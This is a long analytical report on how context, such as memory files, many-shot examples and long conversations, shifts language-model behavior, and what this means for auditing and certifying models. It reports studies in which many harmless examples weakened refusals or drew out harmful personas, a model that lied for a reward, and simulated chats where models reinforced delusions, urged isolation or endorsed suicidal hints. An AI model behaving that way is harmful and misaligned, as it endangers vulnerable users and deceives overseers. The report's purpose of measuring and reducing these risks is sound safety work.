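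Dherin and colleagues also have evidence that the edits resemble those made by training. They gave a small transformer more and more worked examples of a simple mathematical function in its context, and separately fine-tuned a copy (trained it further) on the same examples. Errors fell in similar ways with both methods, and the edits implied by the context pointed in much the same direction as those made by fine-tuning. This gives anyone who accepts that fine-tuning changes a model a reason to think that context does too.

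### What the equivalence leaves out

The edit is different for every token. Suppose that the toy model next processes a token for which A = (0, 1), and that the output with the context is again (1, 1). Then δA is (1, 0), and the formula gives an edit with the rows (0, 2) and (0, 0). With the earlier edit, the model would still turn (0, 1) into (0, 1), as it does with the original weights, but the correct result is (2, 1). *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) shows that each position in a text has its own edit, and Goldwaser and colleagues had to recalculate theirs for every word of the Mars forecast. Fine-tuning, by contrast, makes one edit that applies to every token the model processes.

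No computer makes these edits in ordinary use. Dherin and colleagues describe the edited model as "a different computation that is never performed on the hardware". An auditor who recomputed the hash of the weights file during the conversation would get the same result as before. When the context is removed, both δA and ΔW become zero. Goldwaser and colleagues add that infinitely many other edits would give the same output, and that having an equivalent edit doesn't prove the model is running this learning procedure.

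The bigger problem for certification is that the theorem holds for any prompt, and even for an untrained network with random weights. A greeting has its own ΔW, so if having a ΔW were enough to make a context a change to the model, typing "hello" would invalidate a certificate. A certifier therefore needs something besides the equivalence to tell which changes matter.

Comparing the outputs works better. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, value part of a context by deleting it, running the model again and seeing how far the probabilities move. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p in the full context and q after the deletion, the difference in bits is

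p·log₂(p/q) + (1 − p)·log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

In the ibuprofen example, the invented warning rates are 55 percent for the app and 97 percent for the pharmacy. If deleting the app's instructions and history raised its rate to the pharmacy's, those texts would be worth about 1.3 bits. A history that lowered the rate from 97 percent to 96 would be worth about 0.002 bits. Both contexts have a ΔW, but an auditor would worry only about the first.

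Chlon and Huang found a similar contrast in a network that reconstructs three-dimensional shapes from scattered points. Deleting the 300 points that showed a particular feature produced a measured change of 17.66 bits per query, compared with 0.001 for deleting 300 points from an unaffected area. The measure registers both improvements and harms, so someone still has to judge whether a given change is good or bad.

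Engineers can also change a model's weights so that it behaves as if a text were in its context. Dherin and colleagues combined many token-specific edits into one fixed edit, which they call a "thought patch". In a one-layer model, patches built from more tokens imitated the context more closely on new inputs. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trains a copy of a model to answer without a prompt as the original answers with it, and *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) does something similar for documents, quickly enough to load them on demand. These methods change the model itself, so the behavior no longer depends on the text being present.

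### Whether someone can remove the cause

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative distinguishes memory from learning by how harm from each would be repaired. An operator can delete a harmful document that retrieval brings in, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern that a model has absorbed into its weights.

One example is an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights update as people use it. When CodeBot refuses a request about hacking, users often object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. CodeBot learns that people who object usually have a good reason, so it gradually refuses less for everyone, including people who have never objected. An assistant with frozen weights and a memory file could also start refusing less after storing a note that one user tests security for a living. But that note affects only that user,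 and somebody can find and delete it. CodeBot's weights also hold its safety training, and nothing prevents new learning from overwriting it. In January 2026, the Initiative wrote that learning of this kind had not yet reached the leading models at scale.

Deleting text may not remove its influence, however. To save time, the software that runs a language model keeps intermediate results for every token it has read. Chlon and Huang point out that the results for later tokens already depend on the earlier ones, so a clean deletion means recomputing everything after the deleted passage. Summaries and notes create the same problem on a larger scale. If the wellness app's owner deletes a bad reply from March, a summary that the model wrote in April may still contain the reply's advice.

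Undoing a change to the weights can be easier than the Initiative's comparison suggests, provided that someone kept the old file. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day. But restoring an old file also discards anything useful the model has learned since, and nobody can reliably remove one lesson while keeping the rest. The loss is small after one bad update but large if thousands of users have been teaching the model for months.

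Schulz and Scheuber used a similar distinction to identify what had changed in each of 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them. Their test is whether the behavior persists in a new conversation. In one study, GPT-4 scored as highly anxious on a clinical questionnaire after reading a story about a traumatic event. By this test, the anxious answers came from the context and the model itself was unchanged, because the answers would be gone in a new conversation. Models that researchers had trained on flawed computer code had themselves changed, because their new behavior persists across conversations.

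Schulz and Scheuber take the idea partly from psychiatry. Amphetamines can cause a psychosis that looks like schizophrenia but clears within days of stopping the drug, and diagnostic manuals separate drug-induced disorders from independent ones partly by whether they persist. Schulz and Scheuber also count a file that the software loads at every start as text that the system reads, so a true fresh start leaves it out.

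### A memory file and a fine-tune with the same effect

Suppose the wellness app's owner decides that warnings put people off and tries two versions of the app. The first, Notes, loads the same memory file at the start of every user's conversations. The file records that people disliked repeated warnings and responded well when the app treated an occasional painkiller as fine. The second, Tuned, has no memory file, but the owner has fine-tuned its model on a few hundred friendly replies that contain no warnings. Both versions warn 55% of the time and give matching answers to everything else an auditor asks.

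Osmond and Jego's reasoning implies that the owner has changed the model in Tuned but not in Notes, so only Tuned would need recertifying, although users of both face the same risk. Someone who followed their advice to examine what a developer stores might well find the file, but this would take a separate inspection, and the certificate for Notes would remain valid in the meantime.

Under the theorem, the answer is the opposite, and both have changed. But the app also counts as changed on launch day, because the original system prompt is context too and has its own ΔW. The theorem gives an auditor no reason to care more about a file that discourages warnings than about an instruction to use short sentences.

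The fresh-start test separates the two versions. If a tester removes the file, Notes might go back to warning 97 percent of the time, while Tuned stays at 55 percent. But a user who taps "new chat" gets the file again, so no user of Notes ever has a fresh start in Schulz and Scheuber's sense. Their test correctly shows where the behavior is stored, as intended, but an auditor who relied on it alone would report a warning rate of 97 percent for an app that warns 55 percent of the time. It would be better to run the test twice, once in an ordinary new conversation and once with all the stored text removed. The gap between the results shows how much the stored text contributes.

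Training memories into a model's weights and supplying them as text sometimes lead to nearly the same behavior, but this needs checking. In *Route to Remember* (2026), a model with memories trained into its weights scored 70.2 on questions about a single remembered fact, and one that kept its memories as text scored 69.3. The trained-in memories faded as they aged, though, and looking up the text worked better for material more than about twenty sessions old.

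Other experiments found large differences. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) tested an agent that had to reach a target. In a preregistered comparison, the version that retrieved its memories as text succeeded 23 percentage points more often than the version trained on them. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a fairly small model 109 tasks, such as fixing code and repairing database queries, and let it learn from its earlier attempts. Keeping those attempts in the context raised its success rate from 28.8 to 49.4 percent, more than any method of updating the weights did alone. However, the model then often skipped inspecting the task or verifying its work. Adding training on the same attempts restored some of the checking and raised success slightly, to 51.6 percent. The choice between context and training therefore also affected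 how the model worked, which the success rate alone would not have shown.

Two routes can also produce the same behavior in a test and different behavior outside it. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment in which Olsson and Phelps taught people to fear a face. Some people received a shock after seeing it, some watched another person being shocked, and some were only told that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted alike when they could see the face. When it flashed by too quickly for them to notice, those who had only been told about the shock no longer reacted. Notes and Tuned could similarly behave differently outside a test, perhaps in another language, or late in a long conversation after compaction has dropped part of the file. An auditor who has tested one should not assume the results cover the other, even if a sample of their answers matches.

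### Four practical criteria

An auditor who asks whether the model has changed will get the wrong answer for either Notes or the greeting, depending on the definition. The auditor can instead ask how long the altered behavior lasts, how many users it reaches, whether anyone can read what caused it, and whether anyone can undo it.

A behavior persists if it is still there when a user starts a new conversation with whatever the product loads by default left in place. This is the fresh-start test from the user's position. Notes and Tuned both persist, while odd behavior that appears late in one long chat does not.

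Reach, the number of people who get different answers after a change, explains most of the difference between CodeBot and an assistant that keeps a private note on one user. A change to the weights usually has a wide reach because many people share one file, but a change to memory can reach as many people if the software loads that memory for everyone.

A change is inspectable if someone can find it and read it. A hash shows that a model has been fine-tuned but not what it learned, whereas the file in Notes is plain text. A reviewer can also search a memory file and confirm that it contains nothing about painkillers. No comparable search exists for weights, and *Route to Remember* makes this point when it says "Absence is not inspectable in weights". However, a remark that users dislike repeated warnings looks harmless, and nobody could tell from reading it that the warning rate would fall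 to 55 percent.

A change is reversible if someone can undo it and confirm that it is gone. Undoing a change made through text means deleting the file and any summaries, notes and intermediate results derived from it. A change to the weights can be undone only by restoring a saved copy of the old version and accepting the loss of whatever the model learned later.

| Kind of change | Persistence | Reach | Inspectability | Reversibility |
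|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long chat | Ends with the chat | One user | Readable in the log | Start a new chat |
| One user's memory file | Lasts until someone edits or deletes it | One user | Readable | Delete the file and everything derived from it |
| Memory file loaded for everyone | Lasts until someone edits or deletes it | Every user | Readable | Delete the file and everything derived from it |
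| Detachable add-on to the weights | Lasts while attached | Anyone for whom the software attaches it | Detectable but not readable | Detach it |
| Fine-tune of the main weights | Lasts until someone replaces the file | Everyone who uses that file | Detectable but not readable | Restore the old file and lose later training |

The detachable add-on is a set of extra weights that software can load beside the main file and remove again. *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* (2026) turns each piece of text into a separate add-on and stores the add-ons in a bank, and the software chooses one or none for each question. Every view that depends on where a behavior is stored is hard to apply here, because the learned behavior is in weights rather than text, yet the hash of the main file never changes and the behavior can come and go between one question and the next.

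Persistence and reach together show how outdated the old test results are, and for how many people. By that standard, the owners of Notes and Tuned should both repeat the painkiller tests. Inspectability and reversibility affect how much work this takes. For Notes, a reviewer can start by reading the file, and an engineer can remove it the same afternoon if the tests go badly. A quick remedy may justify lighter checks before launch, but not skipping them, since people will be taking the app's advice until somebody notices the problem.

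None of the four criteria measures how large or harmful a change is. A shared file that replaces "Hi" with "Hello" persists and reaches everyone, but needs no new audit. The operator still has to compare answers with and without the file, and EU law has its own test for when a change requires a new assessment. Reach is also easy to underestimate. Suppose the wellness app keeps a private memory file for each of ten thousand users, and its software fills every file by the same rule, saving the replies that people liked. Each file affects only one person, but all ten thousand users may gradually stop getting warnings. An auditor can't read every file and would do better to test the rule for filling them. That rule is the kind of engineering decision Osmond and Jego want regulators to examine.

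## How examples in the prompt change behavior

Worked examples make it easy to measure how much context changes a model's answers, because researchers can add them gradually and record the answers at each step. Behavior often changes little at first and then switches within a narrow range of example counts, so a test with ten examples and a test with a hundred can give opposite results for the same weights.

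### Teaching a new labeling scheme

A publisher that wants a model to sort texts by school grade can describe each grade in words or show the model some texts that teachers have already graded. Thieffry and Martinc (2026), in *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, tried both with five downloadable models on English and Slovenian texts. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, deleting the written definitions made all of them worse. For Qwen3.5-9B, the average correlation with the official levels fell from 0.60 to 0.47. Adding one graded text per level improved the results substantially, but adding a second and third helped little more.

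Even a few examples per level can make a long prompt. Slovenian textbooks cover 13 grades, so including three texts per grade puts 39 documents in the context. This is already many-shot prompting, which means placing dozens to thousands of worked examples in the context. According to *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026), the context can fit hundreds or thousands of short examples, but usually no more than a few hundred if each one includes written-out reasoning.

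Extra examples stop helping sooner on some tasks than on others. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of how well models detect illicit promotion, tested them with 0 to 128 examples. When choosing between two labels, most models improved and then leveled off, some sooner than others, but with more than two labels they showed no clear plateau even at 128 examples.

Examples can also teach a rule that contradicts a model's training. In *MatheMagic*, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) altered the rules of arithmetic, for instance by making the plus sign mean multiplication, and gave models solved problems without stating the new rule. With no examples, GPT-5 scored 19.8 percent, because ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer to about a fifth of the questions. It scored 73.3 percent with 8 examples, 83.3 percent with 64 and 87.2 percent with 512. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, never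 scored above 20 percent.

Adding more examples sometimes lowers accuracy. In the same experiment, Llama 3 8B reached 32.7 percent accuracy with 64 examples but dropped sharply after 128. *AdapShot* (2026) reports a smaller drop for Llama 3.1 8B, from 76 to 73 percent on a question-answering test, as the number of examples rose from 256 to 512.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried stating the altered rule in words. GPT-4o-mini did far better with the rule and no examples (71.4 percent) than with 512 examples and no rule (47.2 percent). GPT-5 did slightly better with the examples alone (87.2 percent) than with the rule alone (83.7 percent). Many examples can therefore work as well on a strong model as an explicit instruction, but a reviewer who searches the system prompt for instructions would find nothing. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts found in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024)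 that the same effect can weaken a model's trained refusals.

### Each example as evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose a formula for these curves in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They treat a model as if it held beliefs about which of several behaviors the situation calls for. Training gives each behavior a starting probability, or prior, and each example in the context counts as evidence for or against it.

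The formula compares one target behavior with everything else the model might do. It uses odds, the probability of the behavior divided by the probability of its absence, so a behavior that appears 1 percent of the time has odds of 1 to 99. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, evidence multiplies the odds. Logarithms turn that multiplication into addition:

log-odds after the examples = log-odds before + evidence from the examples

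If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to N, the number of examples. Earlier measurements of language models suggest that each further example adds less than the one before. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the nth example adds an amount proportional to n^(−α), where α is between 0 and 1. Summed over N examples, this grows as N^(1−α), which gives

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α)

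Here b is the log-odds of the behavior with no examples, γ sets how much the examples count, and α sets how quickly additional examples lose value. Log-odds L convert to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−L)). The resulting curve is S-shaped, flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

The behavior becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero. Setting the formula to zero and solving for N gives the crossover point, N*:

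0 = b + γN^(1−α)

N^(1−α) = −b/γ

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

This example uses invented values, γ = 0.8 and α = 0.4. A behavior with a default rate of 1 percent has b = ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ −4.595, so the crossover is N* = (4.595/0.8)^(1/0.6), or about 18 examples. If safety training cuts the default rate to 0.01 percent, b falls to about −9.21 and the crossover rises only to about 59 examples.

| Examples in the context | Rate if the default is 1% | Rate if the default is 0.01% |
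|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 20% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 56% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 98% | 30% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 97% |

Making the behavior a hundred times rarer roughly doubles b, which multiplies the number of examples needed to bring it out by only 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2.

The right-hand column also shows that the log-odds can rise a lot before the behavior is common enough to notice. The first 20 examples add 4.8 to the log-odds, but the rate rises only from 0.01 to 1.2 percent. The next 30 add less, about 3.5, but raise the rate to 30 percent. A tester who stopped at 10 examples would see the behavior about once in 400 answers and might reasonably call it rare.

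### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the model would say a certain statement. Three sets describe psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic personalities, and two describe forms of nihilism. "Yes" fits the personality in half the questions and "no" in the other half, so a model can't match it by always agreeing. The researchers tested 25 different numbers of answered examples in the context, from 0 to 128. For each number, they drew 100 random sequences and averaged the probabilities the model assigned to "Yes" and "No".

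The researchers mainly tested Llama 3.1 8B and repeated the tests on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For Llama, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with measurements left out of the fitting, and predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual ones. The crossover correlation was also 0.97 for Gemma, but 0.91 for Qwen. In a further task, Llama labeled sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, with the meanings of the three labels switched around. The correlation was 0.96, but Llama needed many more examples to adopt the new meanings.

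Those correlations are of limited use to an auditor who wants to predict the rate at 100 examples from tests that stop at 10. Besides adding examples, the researchers used activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals as it runs to push it toward or away from a behavior. They fitted the formula to every example count from 0 to 128 at some steering strengths, then tested it on strengths they had left out. The experiment therefore shows that the formula describes a curve well once someone has measured all of it, which is an easier task than predicting the rest of a curve from its start.

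The three models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, and nearly all the questions had two possible answers. The formula also predicts averages over many contexts, so the result in any single context may differ. Every example in the persona tests pointed the same way, but a real history is mixed. In the wellness app, for example, some old replies call an occasional painkiller fine and others may include a warning.

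A separate experiment supports the idea that evidence accumulates. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) estimated the strength of the psychopathic persona from signals inside Llama 3.1 8B, and the estimate rose from 0.33 to 0.95 as the number of matching statements increased.

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, disputes the Bayesian explanation. Liu gave six models of at most 8 billion parameters eight labeled descriptions of animals and asked them to label another as "dog" or "cat". Qwen3-8B recognized dogs 86 percent of the time when the labels were balanced, 42 percent when seven of the eight were "cat", and never when all eight were. Liu then replaced the labels with a mixture of five nonsense words. Four models put 42 to 67 percent of their probability on those words and less than 0.2 percent on "dog". Liu argues that a Bayesian learner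 should treat varied nonsense as uninformative.

The nonsense result is weaker evidence than Liu suggests. Eight examples labeled with nonsense words do support the hypothesis that the next label will be a nonsense word too. The drop from 42 percent to zero is harder to reconcile with a gradual curve. However, Liu counted an answer as right if "dog" was more probable than "cat", and that kind of score can jump when the probabilities move only slightly. The six models also weren't trained as chat assistants. In a chat-trained Llama model that received the examples in its usual chat format, the gap between balanced and one-sided labels shrank to 18 percentage points. The results matter to auditors because one more example can sometimes have a far larger effect than a smooth average implies.

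### Larger and newer models

Bigelow and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B. The formula fitted as well as before, but the crossover came much earlier, after only a few examples. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) had similarly found that larger models were better able to set aside the usual meanings of labels and follow examples in which the labels were reversed. Learning quickly from examples is a large part of what customers want from a capable model, but it can also make the model quicker to pick up unwanted behavior.

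Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, applied the formula to Llama 3.3 70B, using biographical facts about a historical figure as the examples. For each number of facts, they asked the model five questions about who it was, 20 times each. The share of answers that matched the figure followed the predicted S-shaped curve and passed 50 percent at about six facts. Kim, Berczi and Ududec found the same shape across thirteen models and nine personas, with the share passing 50 percent at between 3 and 10 facts.

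GPT-4.1 leveled off at about 90 percent in the identity test. The formula would need an extra term to describe this plateau, because its log-odds keep rising as examples accumulate. Model size didn't determine the result, since GPT-OSS 120B resisted the persona more than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 Next 80B did. Up to 90 facts about German cities, Israeli dishes or birds produced essentially no change of persona, perhaps because no familiar character in the training data connects them.

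*Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) compared GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5 with 4 and 32 examples in the prompt. GPT-4.1 and Llama shifted clearly toward the persona in the examples, while Claude Haiku stayed close to its normal behavior. The researchers think Anthropic's character training is a likely reason, but they did not test this, and most of their samples were small.

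The result also depends on which behavior an auditor measures. After reading examples, GPT-4.1 introduced itself as a fictional villain but still refused to explain how a leader could silence critical journalists. An auditor would report a large effect from the name alone but none from the refusal alone. In a reply to a reader, one of the researchers wrote that this kind of persona "is largely role-play", since the models often recognize that the user wants them to play a character. Users receive the altered answers even if the model is role-playing, but the effect may be weaker in a conversation where nothing suggests role-play.

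Other text in the context can change a curve's starting rate. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a follow-up by the Personascope team, tested whether models would lie for a reward. GLM 5.2 lied in 63 to 69 percent of runs with no system prompt, in 43 percent when the prompt contained only the date, and in 22 percent when it included "you are Claude". Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 almost never lied, with or without the Claude identity. The study did not vary the number of examples, but for a model like GLM 5.2, the starting point b seems to depend on the served configuration as well as the weights, so a curve measured under one system prompt may not apply under another.

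Few curves measured at many example counts exist yet for the strongest models of late 2026. Many of the models tested so far show the S shape, but the crossover ranges from a handful of examples to dozens, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed nearly flat over the range tested. An auditor therefore can't apply one model's values of b, γ and α to another.

### Certifying a range of context lengths

Suppose an auditor compares two models that each show a harmful behavior 0.01 percent of the time by default. For both, α is 0.4, but examples carry twice as much weight for the first model (γ = 0.8) as for the second (γ = 0.4). With 10 examples in the context, the rates are 0.24 and 0.05 percent, and the auditor would need thousands of trials to tell the models apart. Both would pass a 1 percent limit. With 100 examples, the rates are 97 and 5 percent. The test at 10 examples was accurate, but a certificate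 based on it would be almost useless for predicting how the models behave for users with long histories.

Testing a model without examples can understate its ability. GPT-5's score on altered arithmetic without examples is a poor guide to how well it could perform if a user supplied 512 of them. If the task were dangerous, such a test would badly understate the risk.

The most direct remedy is to test with as many examples as the product allows. The auditor also needs to test several intermediate counts, because performance can peak and then decline, as it did for Llama 3 8B. The formula has three unknowns, so predicting the rate for an untested number of examples requires measurements at three or more counts, preferably where the rate is well away from 0 and 100 percent, plus another count to check the prediction. A ceiling like GPT-4.1's would add a fourth unknown. An auditor who can read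 the model's probabilities directly, as Bigelow and colleagues did, can detect a rate of 0.01 percent without collecting tens of thousands of replies.

Berczi and colleagues suggest counting how many harmless examples it takes to induce a harmful persona and using that number as a safety measure before release. The number would be easy to compare across models, but relying on only one could mislead. GPT-4.1 resisted adopting the historical figure's persona more than Llama 3.3 70B did, yet in a test based on the *Terminator* films it gave the villain's answers about 44 percent of the time after one example, while Llama reached only about 30 percent after 32 examples. A certificate would need a separate number for each kind of behavior and example.

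Operators can slow the shift toward the persona. Berczi and colleagues did so by adding ordinary assistant answers to the context. This worked less well when the model had learned the persona through fine-tuning. In a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the biographical facts, ordinary answers recovered 68 percent of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data, but only 14 percent after five.

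An operator can also limit how many old replies reach the model. If an auditor tested the wellness app with up to 50 earlier replies about painkillers in the context, the certificate should state that limit. The certificate would not cover a user with 200 such replies in their history, unless the app removes the extra ones before sending the history to the model.

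## How behavior drifts during long conversations

A conversation can change a model's behavior even when nobody supplies examples. For example, a user might ask for help with a letter, mention a divorce, and forty messages later ask whether the model will miss them. Persona drift is a model's movement away from its trained default character during such a conversation. In most chat products, that default is a helpful, even-tempered assistant that identifies itself as software and suggests a doctor or a friend when the user needs one.

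A model that talks like a pirate because the user asked it to is following a request, not undergoing persona drift. Forgetting an instruction is also different from persona drift, although *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) uses the same term for it. The paper defines drift as divergence from an assigned role and cites an experiment in which it began within eight rounds. A model that forgets an assigned role often moves toward its default. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), three models became less adversarial over the conversation when instructed to be sarcastic, and warmer when instructed to be cold. So if the wellness app's model stops keeping its replies short, it may just be reverting to its trained behavior. Declining accuracy is a separate problem, since a model can misstate a dose the user mentioned an hour ago while still answering in its usual voice.

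### The Assistant Axis

Measuring drift requires a way to tell how far a model is from its default. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for such a measure in the activations of three downloadable models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes text. They vary with the text, and similar behavior tends to produce activations that point in similar directions.

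The researchers drew up 275 roles, including editor, consultant, jester and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. Every model answered 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge model discarded the answers that did not show the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest. They also averaged the activations over each model's ordinary answers.

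They then looked for the direction in which the roles differed most. It was nearly the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lie toward one end, ghosts and bards toward the other, and the default assistant is almost at the edge on the consultants' side. The Assistant Axis itself has a simpler definition:

axis = average activation of the default assistant − average activation of the fully played roles

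A reply's position is how far its activations extend along this direction. Lu and colleagues showed that position also affects behavior, by adding to the activations to change it. When prompted to act as an economist, Qwen normally said that Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

### Which conversations move a model

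To test how ordinary conversation affects behavior, the researchers had a stronger model play the user in chats of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 chats each on coding, writing, therapy-like talk, and philosophical talk about AI. The three tested models had no system prompt. In coding and writing, their replies drifted slightly but stayed within the assistant's usual range. In the therapy-like and philosophical chats, all three moved much further toward the non-assistant end of the scale. This happened with each of the three models used to play the user.

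The measurements fit a quick response to the latest user message better than a gradual drift. The text of that message alone explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. Requests for checklists, technical explanations or edits kept models near the assistant end, while messages that disclosed emotional distress or pressed the model about its own nature moved them away from it.

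Drift can reverse. In one chat, Qwen took on a persona willing to help with financial crime, and a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back into the assistant's range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs, after complying with the earlier ones every time. What a user writes also depends on the conversation so far, since people rarely open with their most painful disclosure. An auditor who fills a chat with small talk up to turn 15 and then asks a test question will probably miss the behavior a distressed user would see at the same point.

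Models also tend to give more harmful answers when they are further from their default assistant persona, though the two are only moderately correlated. Lu and colleagues generated 2,750 opening turns with various role prompts and followed each one with 440 harmful requests. The correlation between the position of the opening reply and the rate of harmful answers had an absolute value between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounts for roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation. Replies near the assistant end were very rarely harmful. The role itself also matters, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both are about equally far from the assistant.

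That experiment moved the models away from their default by asking them to play roles, so it shows what can happen there but not how often ordinary conversation leads there. The evidence that unrequested drift causes harm is a few case studies with simulated users, which are alarming but can't be used to compute a failure rate. In one, Qwen at first hedged about whether it was conscious. By the end, it was assuring the user, despite their family's worry, that they were "touching the edges of something real". In two others, Qwen encouraged a user to withdraw from everyone else, and Llama endorsed a user's hints at suicide.

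### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also tried holding models in place. Their method, activation capping, lets activations vary freely until they fall below a minimum position on the Assistant Axis, and then raises them to that minimum:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation at one layer, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along the axis, and τ is the minimum. Suppose τ is 5. If the position is 7, the smaller of 7 − 5 = 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If the position is 2, the smaller of 2 − 5 = −3 and 0 is −3, so the formula adds 3v and the position becomes 5. The part of the activation perpendicular to the axis does not change.

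The researchers set τ at about the assistant's typical position and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 prompts that assign the model a persona to elicit harmful answers, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 percent. Anthropic, some of whose researchers took part, reports roughly 50 percent in its summary. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. When the researchers replayed the case studies with capping, Qwen stopped reinforcing the user's delusions, and Llama recognized the signs of serious distress.

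Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time, so a 60 percent cut would still leave about a quarter to a third of them working. The researchers chose the layers and the minimum using results from these same tests, so the gain might be smaller on new prompts. Capping also requires access to a model's activations, which operators who rent a model usually lack. None of the three models tested was among the most advanced of its time, and none ran with step-by-step reasoning switched on.

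Some changes in behavior also lie outside the axis. *Social Priors* (2026) examined four adapted versions of Qwen 3 32B, all of which had moved away from the assistant end. Capping them did not change how strongly they endorsed the beliefs about the world from their adaptation. A certificate for a served configuration would have to list capping, since the same weights file behaves differently with and without it, but a cap would not show that the model's other behavior is sound.

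### Persona drift in real coding sessions

Fifteen turns is short for a coding agent, which may work for hours and take thousands of steps. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from 29 users of Claude Code or Codex. The sessions ran from 28 to 2,484 user turns and included 169 compactions in total.

Questioning an agent partway through a task would change how it does the rest. Ding and colleagues therefore copy the context at a chosen step, put a question to the copy, record the answer and discard the copy, a method they call snapshot-then-probe. The main questions are about the model's own preferences and feelings about coding, such as which programming language it likes best and whether it ever gets tired of helping with bugs. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 3. An answer that begins by denying personal preferences scores high, and one that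 picks Python because "the feedback loop is instant" scores 0.

For comparison, the same model answers the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure. The drift gap is the difference:

drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after a real session, a gap of 0.83.

Ding and colleagues measured this gap for 23 models from ten organizations at points along one Claude Code session of 9,643 steps. They used 12 points for all but one model. Seventeen models had a gap of at least 0.30. Neither a model's maker nor its use of step-by-step reasoning predicted whether it was one of them. Among Anthropic's models, Haiku 4.5 had one of the largest gaps and Opus 4.1 had none. In a later test of newer models on ten sessions, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Fable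 5.1, and practically zero for GPT-6.

Across all 57 sessions, the gap was already there at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards, rather than building up over hours of work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed one after a single step, Haiku 4.5 by step 5 and Sonnet 4.6 by step 25. *Drift No More?* (2025) similarly found that drift levels off in much shorter exchanges. Compaction made little difference either way, with an average change of 0.03 points across the 169 events, so an operator can't count on a summary to return the model to its default.

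### What the drift gap measures

When Ding and colleagues shuffled the contents of the session or replaced it with one from an unrelated project, the scores moved by about as much as with the original history. The shift seems to come from real agent work in general rather than from what the user and the model did together in a particular session. Almost no model showed a gap on questions with plain factual answers, such as what the capital of France is.

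The size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5 over all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165. Averages from five judge models ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, and their consensus was about 0.04, close to one percent of the scale. The judges did agree on which of four models drifted more, so the ranking is more trustworthy than a statement that some model "lost 0.3 points". Any certificate that quoted such a number would have to name the judge.

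The researchers countered the drift on these questions by inserting one scripted exchange, about 78 tokens long, before the question. The exchange reminded the model that it was an AI without aesthetic preferences and demonstrated a one-line answer to a simple request. Scores rose close to the maximum for nearly all models, including some that had not drifted. On Sonnet 4.5, the effect lasted at least 20 more turns.

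Part of that success comes from the design, because the reminder denies that the model has preferences and the test questions are about those preferences. The control experiments suggest that much of the rest is a generic reset, in which any brief, orderly exchange brings the model's output back into line. On Sonnet 5, answers averaged 1.54 with nothing inserted and 2.91 with the scripted exchange. Placebo exchanges of the same shape, about note headings, unit conversions or numbered lists, raised the average to between 1.90 and 2.16. Stating the instruction twice, without any demonstration, did as well as the full exchange. When the task was to follow a strict output format, the placebo worked about as well as the reminder, raising the pass rate from 82 percent to 89, compared with 90 for the reminder.

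### Why the two studies disagree about coding

Lu and colleagues found that coding conversations kept models in their default character, while Ding and colleagues found that coding sessions moved most models out of it. Ding and colleagues point to length as the explanation, since their sessions run to thousands of steps. But three of the four Claude models they examined closely had drifted by step 25, which counts against that explanation. Giving a model the full text of a session instead of a fixed-size extract also made little difference.

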